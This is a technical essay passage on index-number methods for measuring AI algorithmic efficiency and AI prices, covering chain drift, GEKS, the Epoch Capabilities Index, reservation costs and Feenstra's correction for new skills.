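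Saturated benchmarks make the problem worse, because a small change in score near the top of a test corresponds to a large change in compute. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, going from 50 to 52 percent takes about 0.4 points on the Capabilities Index, while going from 97 to 99 percent takes 5.3, using the slope that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives for this test. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure of 7 points for each threefold gain in efficiency, the first gain corresponds to 6 percent more compute and the second to 2.3 times as much. Ordinary variation between runs of a saturated test could therefore look like large swings in efficiency.

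Turnover of tests is also a likely cause. Fox and colleagues found that product churn, the share of spending on products that were new that year, was the best predictor of the drift that remained even in their better indices. All their predictors together explained only about an eighth of the variation between categories. Still, AI composites have extreme churn, as the Artificial Analysis index did in 2026.

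Of the published AI indices, Korinek and McKelvey's chained index over tiers of model capability is the most likely to drift as television price indices do. The price of a tier falls over time, and its share of spending probably rises at first and then shrinks as buyers move to better models. If so, the index's estimated fall of 97 percent a year is too large. This is uncertain because Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler warn that IT services don't show the price pattern they found for devices, and because a tier is a much broader item than a single television. A direct comparison over the tiers that have existed longest would help to settle the question.

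### Fewer links, or better chosen ones

The simplest remedy is to link less often. Cage and colleagues found that updating the weights less often reduces drift with both the Törnqvist and the old-basket formula. But the baskets at the two ends of a longer link differ more, so the disagreement between formulas returns.

A sensible rule for AI is to add a link only when compute shares have changed by more than their usual fluctuation. In the running example, the share for text prediction falls from 80 to 50 to 20 percent, so every date should get a link. If a laboratory's share for text prediction moves between 78 and 82 percent from month to month, monthly links would add noise and hardly any information. Averaging the shares over a year before linking also helps, because it keeps a single large training run from dominating the shares at any one date.

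Another approach links each date to the most similar earlier date instead of the one just before it. Diewert recommends measuring similarity with predicted shares. The measure combines the amounts from one date with the costs from the other to predict the shares, adds up the squared differences from the actual shares, and then does the same with the dates swapped. The result is 0 if all costs have changed in proportion, and it can't exceed 2. In the two-skill example, dates 1 and 2 score 0.12 and dates 0 and 2 score 0, so date 2 links directly to date 0, which removes the drift.

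The method helped much less with real prices. The median gap between the chained Törnqvist index and the index that estimates all months together was 0.13 percentage points a month with ordinary links and 0.09 with similarity links. Fox and colleagues explain that the most similar month was usually the previous one, so the two chains were often identical. The same would probably hold for AI, because costs mostly fall and rarely return to an earlier pattern.

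### A check against the direct comparison

Correa Walsh suggested a test for drift that works whatever links the chain uses. An analyst adds an artificial last date with the same costs and amounts as the first, and without drift the full chain returns to 1. With the Törnqvist formula, the chain's final value is the chained index divided by the direct one, which is 9.0 ÷ 8.0 = 1.13 in the running example.

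Not all of that 1.13 is error. Kurtzon separates "good" drift, which occurs because a chain keeps up with what people buy, from "bad" drift, which occurs because the formula fails to return to its starting point. The costs in the running example never returned to their old level, and its chain is path-dependent for reasons unrelated to bounces. A gap that widens as the links get shorter is a better sign of trouble, and Fox and colleagues found one when they went from quarterly to monthly links.

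Measured drift also depends on the starting date. Cage and colleagues measured a drift of nearly 5.0 percent when they started in December 1999 and 0.2 percent when they started a month later, because December shopping is unusual. An AI series that starts in the month of a huge training run could be distorted in the same way, so the check is worth repeating from several starting dates.

### Estimating all dates together

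Statisticians who compare price levels between countries have a similar problem, because comparing France with Poland through Germany may not give the same answer as comparing them directly. They deal with it by estimating all the countries' price levels together, and since about 2010 economists have used these multilateral methods to compare prices between dates.

The most common one is GEKS, named after Gini, Eltetö, Köves and Szulc. To compare two dates, it calculates the change between them by way of each date in the data in turn, then takes the geometric mean of the results. In the two-skill example, there are three routes from date 0 to date 2. The routes through dates 0 and 2 are the direct comparison, which gives 1, and the route through date 1 is the Törnqvist chain, which gives 1.15. The geometric mean of 1, 1 and 1.15 is 1.05. GEKS gives 2.35 for the step from date 0 to date 1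 and 0.445 for the step from date 1 to date 2, and these multiply to the same 1.05. Chained and direct GEKS results always agree.

For this reason, Fox and colleagues describe such indices as free from chain drift. By the stricter standard that an index should return to 1 when costs return to their original levels, the example still has an error of 5 percent. The error shrinks as the data grow, and would be about 1 percent with 12 dates if B's cost were low on only one of them.

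The drawback of GEKS is that adding a new date revises earlier figures. At date 1 of the running example, there are only two dates, so GEKS gives the ordinary Törnqvist figure of 2.34 for the first step. When date 2 is added, the figure for the first step becomes 2.25, and the whole period comes to 8.3. The first step changes even though the data for dates 0 and 1 are the same, because the average now includes the routes through date 2.

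Statistical offices don't accept this, because governments and employers tie payments to published inflation. Instead, they run the method on a moving window, such as the latest 25 months, and add only the newest month to the published series. (Zhu's index of AI prices also uses a rolling window.) Each addition is a link in a chain, so a little drift returns. Fox and colleagues put this drift at 1.3 percentage points over the eight years for the median category, when each new month is linked using an average over all the months the windows share.

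Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler object that GEKS leaves a different error uncorrected. A direct comparison of two dates holds quality constant at the average of the goods on sale at those dates. A chain changes this reference quality at every link, as does a GEKS comparison through a third date, so part of the improvement in quality is counted as a fall in price. A chained index of AI efficiency would probably have a similar problem. The compute that the Transformer saved over LSTMs depended on the level of performance, so a chain with each link measured at the current level would combine savings from different levels. Fixing the level for each skill avoids this, as long as that level stays relevant.

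The alternative Aizcorbe and Ripperger-Suhler prefer is the regression in their table. It explains the logarithm of every price by one effect for the date and one for the product, with products weighted by their share of spending:

*log price = date effect + product effect + error*

The date effects form the index, and there are no links to accumulate. The regression by Mertens and colleagues similarly estimates the effects of all release periods at once. The price regression gives 1.07 for the two-skill example.

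This regression suits skills badly because it assumes that each product's price relative to the others stays the same, and it treats any deviation as error. When one skill's multiplier is 2 and another's is 10, the index has to weigh that deviation. GEKS with Törnqvist comparisons keeps each skill's own multiplier, so it seems the better choice for an efficiency index whose publisher can accept revisions.

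### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI researchers already use a jointly estimated scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures capability, not compute, so it is not an efficiency index. But it compares models from different years that took few of the same tests, a situation where a chained index would normally be tempting.

It assumes that each model has a capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which says how quickly scores rise with capability:

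*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))*

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from all the scores, without using release dates. A lucky score in 2024 therefore distorts the estimate for that model, and slightly for others scored on the same benchmark, but it doesn't multiply every later value as an error in one link of a chained index would.

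Comparisons across years still depend on overlap. If two models have no test in common, the comparison between them relies on other models that share tests with both. The fit uses all these connections at once, much as GEKS averages every route, but the result is uncertain when there are too few connections. Epoch AI therefore drops any model with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 percent, the range in which a test can still tell models apart.

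The formula alone doesn't fix the scale, so the fit needs two conventions. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models have no error interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

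Fixed anchors keep the numbers familiar, but other models' scores can still change. Suppose new benchmark results raise the estimated underlying distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5 percent. The anchors stay 20 points apart, so all other distances on the index shrink. Claude Fable 5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 32.5 points in September 2026, would fall to about 31 even though none of its own benchmark scores had changed.

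New benchmarks are added often. The 2025 paper used 38, and Epoch AI's *Overview* reported 41 in June 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), seven more had been added by 8 July, and by September there were 59. Epoch AI warns that values "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed", and that it may revisit the anchors.

Old scores can change too. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* documents a revision to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The first version had errors in 43 percent of the problems in its lower three tiers and 40 percent of those in its top tier. Epoch AI now rescales the old results so that the highest possible score counts as 100 percent, which turns a 30 percent score on the lower tiers into 53 percent. If a model has also been tested on the corrected version, Epoch AI uses only that score.

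The effect of a year of revisions is visible if we convert the capabilities in the 2025 paper to the current scale, using the same two anchor models:

| Model | 2025 paper, converted | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.0 | 126.2 | +1.2 |
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.7 | 137.6 | +0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.8 | 141.8 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 | +2.3 |
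| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 | +1.5 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 | +0.4 |

Some of these shifts come from changes in method rather than new benchmarks. The paper fitted its model by least squares, whereas the current index uses a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values. The paper also listed some models at one particular setting, whereas the index now takes each model's best score across settings. The shifts are small next to the 36 points that separate GPT-4 from Claude Fable 5, and most of the converted figures lie within the 90 percent intervals of the September table. They matter more when comparing models with similar scores. The gap between o1-mini and o1 doubled from 3 points to 6, and at the recent pace of 14 points a year, the extra 3 points equal two to three months of progress.

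The newest scores are probably the least settled. Few models do well on a new benchmark at first, so most of its results are near zero, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the fit then overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. Results from later models correct the estimate and change the scores that depended on it. Growth rates should come from a single edition of the index, because scores copied at different times may differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

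Joint estimation also does not settle how to weight the skills. The fit gives more influence to benchmarks that separate models well, whether or not anyone uses compute on the skills they test. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fell short on GeoBench, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse, and a single capability number does not show these differences. An efficiency index estimated the same way would still need compute shares to weight those skills.

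## Skills that were out of reach in the base year

Every index so far, including the joint estimates, compares the compute a skill required at two dates. If the old algorithms could not produce the skill with any affordable amount of compute, there is no earlier figure to compare against, so the skill has no multiplier.

Skills may often be out of reach in the base year. In a 2026 note on ways to measure AI agents, METR draws each model's score on a task as a curve that rises with spending. If better algorithms made every score cheaper by the same factor, one multiplier would describe the difference between two models. METR sees some reason to think that new models instead matter most at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. It cites McFadyen and colleagues, who found that the gains between generations in their tests came mainly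 from models completing more tasks, and doing so more reliably, rather than from greater efficiency.

Whether a skill was out of reach also depends on how difficult a version of it the index measures. Base-year algorithms that could never finish a week-long programming job may have finished ten-minute ones, so agentic work can have a multiplier at the easy level and none at the hard one. Measuring only the easy level avoids the problem, but the index then misses the long jobs people now want agents to do.

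### What each index does with the gap

Suppose that in the running example no affordable amount of compute could do agentic work at date 0, and that developers put its 5 units into reasoning. The date 0 shares are then 80 percent for text prediction and 20 for reasoning, and everything from date 1 onwards stays the same. Between date 0 and date 2 the indices give:

| Index | What happens to agentic work | Overall multiplier |
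|---|---|---|
| Old basket | No weight | 4.7 |
| New basket | 40% weight on an infinite multiplier | Infinite |
| Fisher, Törnqvist | Some weight on an infinite multiplier | Infinite |
| Chained Törnqvist | Counts only from date 1 | 9.4 |

The old basket gives the same 4.7 as when agentic work was available all along, because it contained hardly any agentic work in that case and contains none in this one. The 4.7 is still a valid lower bound, but it does not reflect the arrival of agents. The new basket's upper bound is also valid but useless. The Walsh index drops the skill without warning, because the geometric mean of its old and new amounts is zero.

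The chained index looks more sensible, but it misses the change that made agentic work possible. That change happened between date 0 and date 1, and the first step compares only text prediction and reasoning, the skills available at both dates, which gives 2.44. The second step includes agentic work, but only its later 8-fold gain.

Leaving a skill out of a link amounts to assuming that it improved exactly as much as the average of the others. With the date 1 basket, for example, the first link over the two common skills is 2.75, and including agentic work with a multiplier of 2.75 gives the same result. That multiplier seems much too low for a skill that went from impossible to a fifth of all compute.

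The compute an old model would need for a skill that seems out of reach may be enormous instead of infinite, because a developer can run the model many times and keep the best attempt. METR's note cites results for AlphaCode, a programming system that DeepMind built in 2022. It solved almost no problems with a single attempt, over 15 percent with 1,000 attempts and over 30 percent with a million. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts, the skill does have a compute requirement, provided someone can recognise the success.

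Assigning a huge base-year requirement to a skill that was out of reach hardly helps, because the formulas still give very different results. If agentic work had a multiplier of a million between date 0 and date 2, the new basket would give about 400,000, Fisher about 1,400 and Törnqvist 73. Most of that million-fold fall in the requirement would also be worthless to developers, who would not have used agents at half the original requirement or at a hundredth of it. Only the part of the fall after somebody starts to want the skill has any value.

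### Reservation costs

In 1940, the British economist John Hicks proposed using ordinary index formulas for new products and filling in the missing price with the reservation price, which is the lowest price at which buyers would have bought none of the product (Diewert and Feenstra, 2022, *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*). For an AI skill, the reservation cost is the lowest amount of compute per unit at which developers would not have used the skill at all.

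The reservation cost has no effect on the old basket, which contains none of the skill. It makes the other indices finite. For the first step of the running example, with the reservation cost given as a multiple of what agentic work takes at date 1, they are:

| Reservation cost | Old basket | New basket | Fisher | Törnqvist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the date 1 cost | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
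| 10 times | 2.2 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 2.2 | 22 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

The Törnqvist index is again the least sensitive to the assumed multiple, which nobody can observe. Raising that multiple from 3 to 100 still increases the Törnqvist index by more than 40 percent and almost triples the Fisher index.

For some tasks, the cost of human labour caps the reservation cost. METR's note compares the cost of reaching the same score with an agent and with a person, and describes a measure by Erol and colleagues that assigns each problem to the cheaper of a model and a human expert. Suppose an expert charges $200 for a job that an agent now does for $10. A buyer who can hire the expert would not pay an agent more than $200, so the multiplier is at most 20, however much compute the old algorithms would have needed.

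A ceiling based on the cost of human labor is useful for work that people were already paying for. It is too high for METR's "Cadillac tasks", which nobody would have paid a person to do, and it doesn't exist for tasks no person can do. The ceiling is also in dollars, so converting it into compute requires a price for compute and makes the index depend partly on wages.

### Feenstra's correction

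Another approach uses the share of compute that goes to new skills, which avoids the need for a reservation cost. It comes from Feenstra (1994), *New Product Varieties and the Measurement of International Prices*, a study of six manufactured goods that the United States imported from a growing number of countries. Import price indices left out the new suppliers, which made Americans' imports appear to rise very steeply with income, when part of the increase was a response to a wider choice of goods. The correction accounted for only part of this effect.

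Translated into multipliers, with *e* for the elasticity of substitution and "common skills" for those in use at both dates, the correction is:

*true gain = gain on common skills × (old share of common skills ÷ new share of common skills)^(1 ÷ (e − 1))*

The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution is the same for every pair of skills and greater than 1, that developers choose optimally, and that their preferences among the common skills don't change. The gain on common skills is the Sato–Vartia index, which is exact when that elasticity is constant. The old share is 1 unless developers have dropped a skill since the base year.

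The second factor follows from *c*, the least compute that produces one unit of value. Developers with access to a new skill can produce that unit with less compute than developers who have only the common ones. Under a constant elasticity, the share of compute they leave in the common skills reveals how much less:

*new share of common skills = (c with all skills ÷ c with common skills only)^(e − 1)*

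Solving for the ratio of the two values of *c* gives the correction. This doesn't require knowing how much compute the new skill would have needed at the old date.

If 20 percent of compute goes to new skills, the common skills keep 80 percent, and the correction is a power of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. At an elasticity of 3 the exponent is 1/2, and the correction multiplies the gain by √1.25, or 1.12. At an elasticity of 1.5 the exponent is 2, and the factor is 1.25², or 1.56. The factor is larger at the lower elasticity because developers who are reluctant to swap one skill for another will move a fifth of their compute only if the new skills are worth a lot to them, while those who swap readily will do so for a small advantage.

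Skills that disappear lower the factor. If developers had also abandoned a skill that took 10 percent of their compute at the old date, the ratio would be 0.9 ÷ 0.8, and the factor at an elasticity of 3 would fall from 1.12 to 1.06. In the best-known application of the formula, Broda and Weinstein put the American gain from new import varieties at 2.6 percent of GDP in 2001. Feenstra, who invented the correction, points out in a lecture, *Measuring the Gains from Trade under Monopolistic Competition* (2009), that they left out any domestic varieties that the imports drove off the market.

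The lecture also covers a problem that AI skills are likely to share. Demand for a new product usually grows for some years as buyers learn about it, which breaks the assumption of constant wants. Broda and Weinstein therefore kept treating a supplier as new for the whole period after their base year. In the running example, this means treating agentic work as new at date 2, when it takes 40 percent of compute, instead of only at date 1, when it takes 20. The two approaches give:

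| Elasticity | Agentic work new only at date 1 (chained) | Agentic work still new at date 2 (direct) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| 1.5 | 14.8 | 19.9 |

Without the correction, the direct figure is lower because it omits agentic work, including its 8-fold gain in the second step. With the correction, the results range from 9.3 to 19.9. If developers' choices followed a single elasticity, the two columns would agree at that elasticity. Their values cross near an elasticity of 2, but the shares were not constructed to fit a single elasticity, so this is weak evidence for any particular value.

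### The elasticity nobody has measured

When the elasticity is close to 1, small changes in it change the correction a lot, because the exponent divides by *e* − 1. The formula fails at an elasticity of 1 or below, where a basket missing any one skill is worth nothing and the gain from a new skill is infinite. This can't be right for agentic work, since developers got plenty of value from AI before agents worked. For the same reason, the elasticity of 0.7 that Shapiro and Wilcox found for American consumer goods can't be applied to new skills.

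Diewert and Feenstra raise a related doubt about elasticities above 1. A constant elasticity implies an infinite reservation price, since some buyer always wants a little of the product however expensive it gets. They think this "seems high" and that the method may therefore overstate the benefit of new products. For comparison they use a lower bound suggested by the economist Jerry Hausman, which replaces the demand curve with a straight line through the point where buyers are now. The straight line reaches zero demand at a finite price, and the gain is the product's share of spending divided by twice its own elasticity of demand. Applied to new skills with 20 percent of compute, the two methods give:

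| Elasticity of substitution | Gain from the new skills, constant elasticity | Gain, straight-line demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 205% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 8% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 6% | 2.5% |

The straight-line figures are at most half of the others, and a small fraction of them at low elasticities. They are a lower bound if the true demand curve flattens out as costs fall, which is the usual assumption. A cautious analyst could report the right-hand column as a minimum, but at an elasticity of 1.2 that minimum is 10 percent, which rules out very little.

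Diewert and Feenstra tested the constant-elasticity assumption on 19 varieties of frozen orange juice in a grocery store near Chicago. Three varieties were missing from the shelves for some of the 39 four-week periods, so they counted as new products when they returned. The constant-elasticity method gave gains about six times as large as those from quadratic preferences, which imply finite reservation prices and make the Fisher index exact. The 95 percent confidence intervals didn't overlap. Estimated demand for the new varieties was about three times as elastic under the more flexible quadratic form, which means shoppers regarded them as closer substitutes for juice they could already buy.

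The result is a reason for caution about agentic work, which may complement reasoning while replacing text prediction. The formula would still produce an answer, with no sign of an error.

There is no estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI skills, even as a single number. *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), estimates how firms substitute between inputs, including AI capital, not how a developer divides compute between text prediction and agents. Diewert and Feenstra consider the elasticity fairly easy to estimate for shop goods. Their method follows many products over many months and relates changes in each one's share of spending to changes in its relative price. Doing the same for AI would require compute shares and compute requirements by skill at many dates, which developers don't publish.

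A laboratory that keeps such records could start by estimating the elasticity from the skills it had from the beginning. In the running example, the ratio of reasoning's share to text prediction's rises 8-fold between date 0 and date 2, while reasoning's multiplier is 4 times text prediction's. Since 4^1.5 = 8, the elasticity is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. The correction then gives 11.0 for the chain and 10.1 for the direct comparison, a much narrower range than in the table. But this method uses the elasticity between two old skills to value a new one, and it assumes that demand didn't change.

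### How much new models matter in AI prices

No one has measured the gain from a new AI skill, but the paper by Zhu on the dollar prices of AI services measures something similar, the effect of new models on a price index. The November 2026 version covers January 2025 to July 2026 and uses 21,024 posted prices for text and code models. Zhu compares two kinds of index:

- A matched-model index follows each model's own price from month to month, so a model joins only in its second month with a price. It fell by 0.07 a year in natural logarithms, or about 7 percent.
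- A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on capability, then tracks the price of a fixed level of capability. It fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, or about 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.11 to 0.89.

The matched-model index missed about 86 percent of the fall. Prices of models already on sale barely changed, and the average posted price rose slightly. New models, however, offered more capability at similar prices. A matched-model index can't record this, for the same reason that a chained index misses a skill's gain when the skill enters.

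Half of the change happened in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and two smaller versions of GPT-5 entered the data. In those months, models with prices in both the current and the previous month moved the index by at most 0.002. Some of the February movement came from models that were new to the dataset but not to the market, as refitting the index without the models actually released that month removed only 57 percent of the movement. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall.

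The index is sensitive to the choice of period because its fall depends on two months. Starting in February 2025 instead of January cuts the yearly fall from 0.51 to 0.43. Adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73, the figure in the paper's first version. Zhu dropped August because its prices came from live web pages instead of archived copies, and that month's fall reflected the change of source.

The capability scale matters even more. Zhu estimates each model's capability from its scores on 64 benchmarks, including ten "anchors" that link older models to newer ones. Six anchors behaved differently for models of different years, possibly because their questions had leaked into training data. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models (correlation 0.998). But it reduced the estimated yearly fall from 0.89 to 0.38 when the regression treated the capability estimates as exact.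 The regression depends on the distances between models, which can change even when their ranking doesn't. Across Zhu's two sets of anchors and three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates, the fall ranges from 0.34 to 0.89, and two of the six intervals include zero.

The direction of the gap between the two indices is therefore fairly convincing, but its size is not. The regression also avoids the problem of unreachable skills, using a method that an index of skills can't. It estimates what a new model would have cost earlier from the prices of other models on the same scale. This works well when both weaker and stronger models were already on sale. If the new model is stronger than any on sale, the regression has to extrapolate, and if the model has a skill that no earlier model had, there is no scale to extrapolate along.

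Zhu's figures are also prices of whole models, each with a single capability number, rather than compute per skill. A model that became much better at agentic work and no better at anything else would count as somewhat more capable. The price of a completed task is closer to what an efficiency index measures, but Zhu could not establish that it fell after adjusting for quality. All twelve intervals for that part of the study include zero, mainly because the number of tokens each model needed came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

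Korinek and McKelvey deliberately add each new tier to their chained index a month late so that its arrival doesn't artificially inflate the index. The rule is reasonable because a new tier has no earlier price to compare with, but it gives the tier's arrival no value beyond the average price change of the older tiers. Their paper cites a similar omission. Hausman estimated that the telecommunications part of the US consumer price index was too high by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it left out mobile phone service.

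Feenstra's correction gives a rough estimate of how much the rule could leave out. Suppose that four new tiers appear in a year and each takes 10 percent of spending in its first month. At an elasticity of substitution of 3, each tier multiplies the gain by 1.05 and the four together multiply it by 1.23, so the index's 35-fold yearly gain in tokens per dollar would rise to about 43-fold. At an elasticity of 1.5, the four together multiply it by 2.3, and the gain would be about 81-fold. The smaller correction seems more likely because neighbouring tiers are probably close substitutes, since a buyer can usually make do with a slightly weaker model. This argument doesn't apply to a skill such as agentic work, because text prediction can't replace it for someone who needs a long job done.
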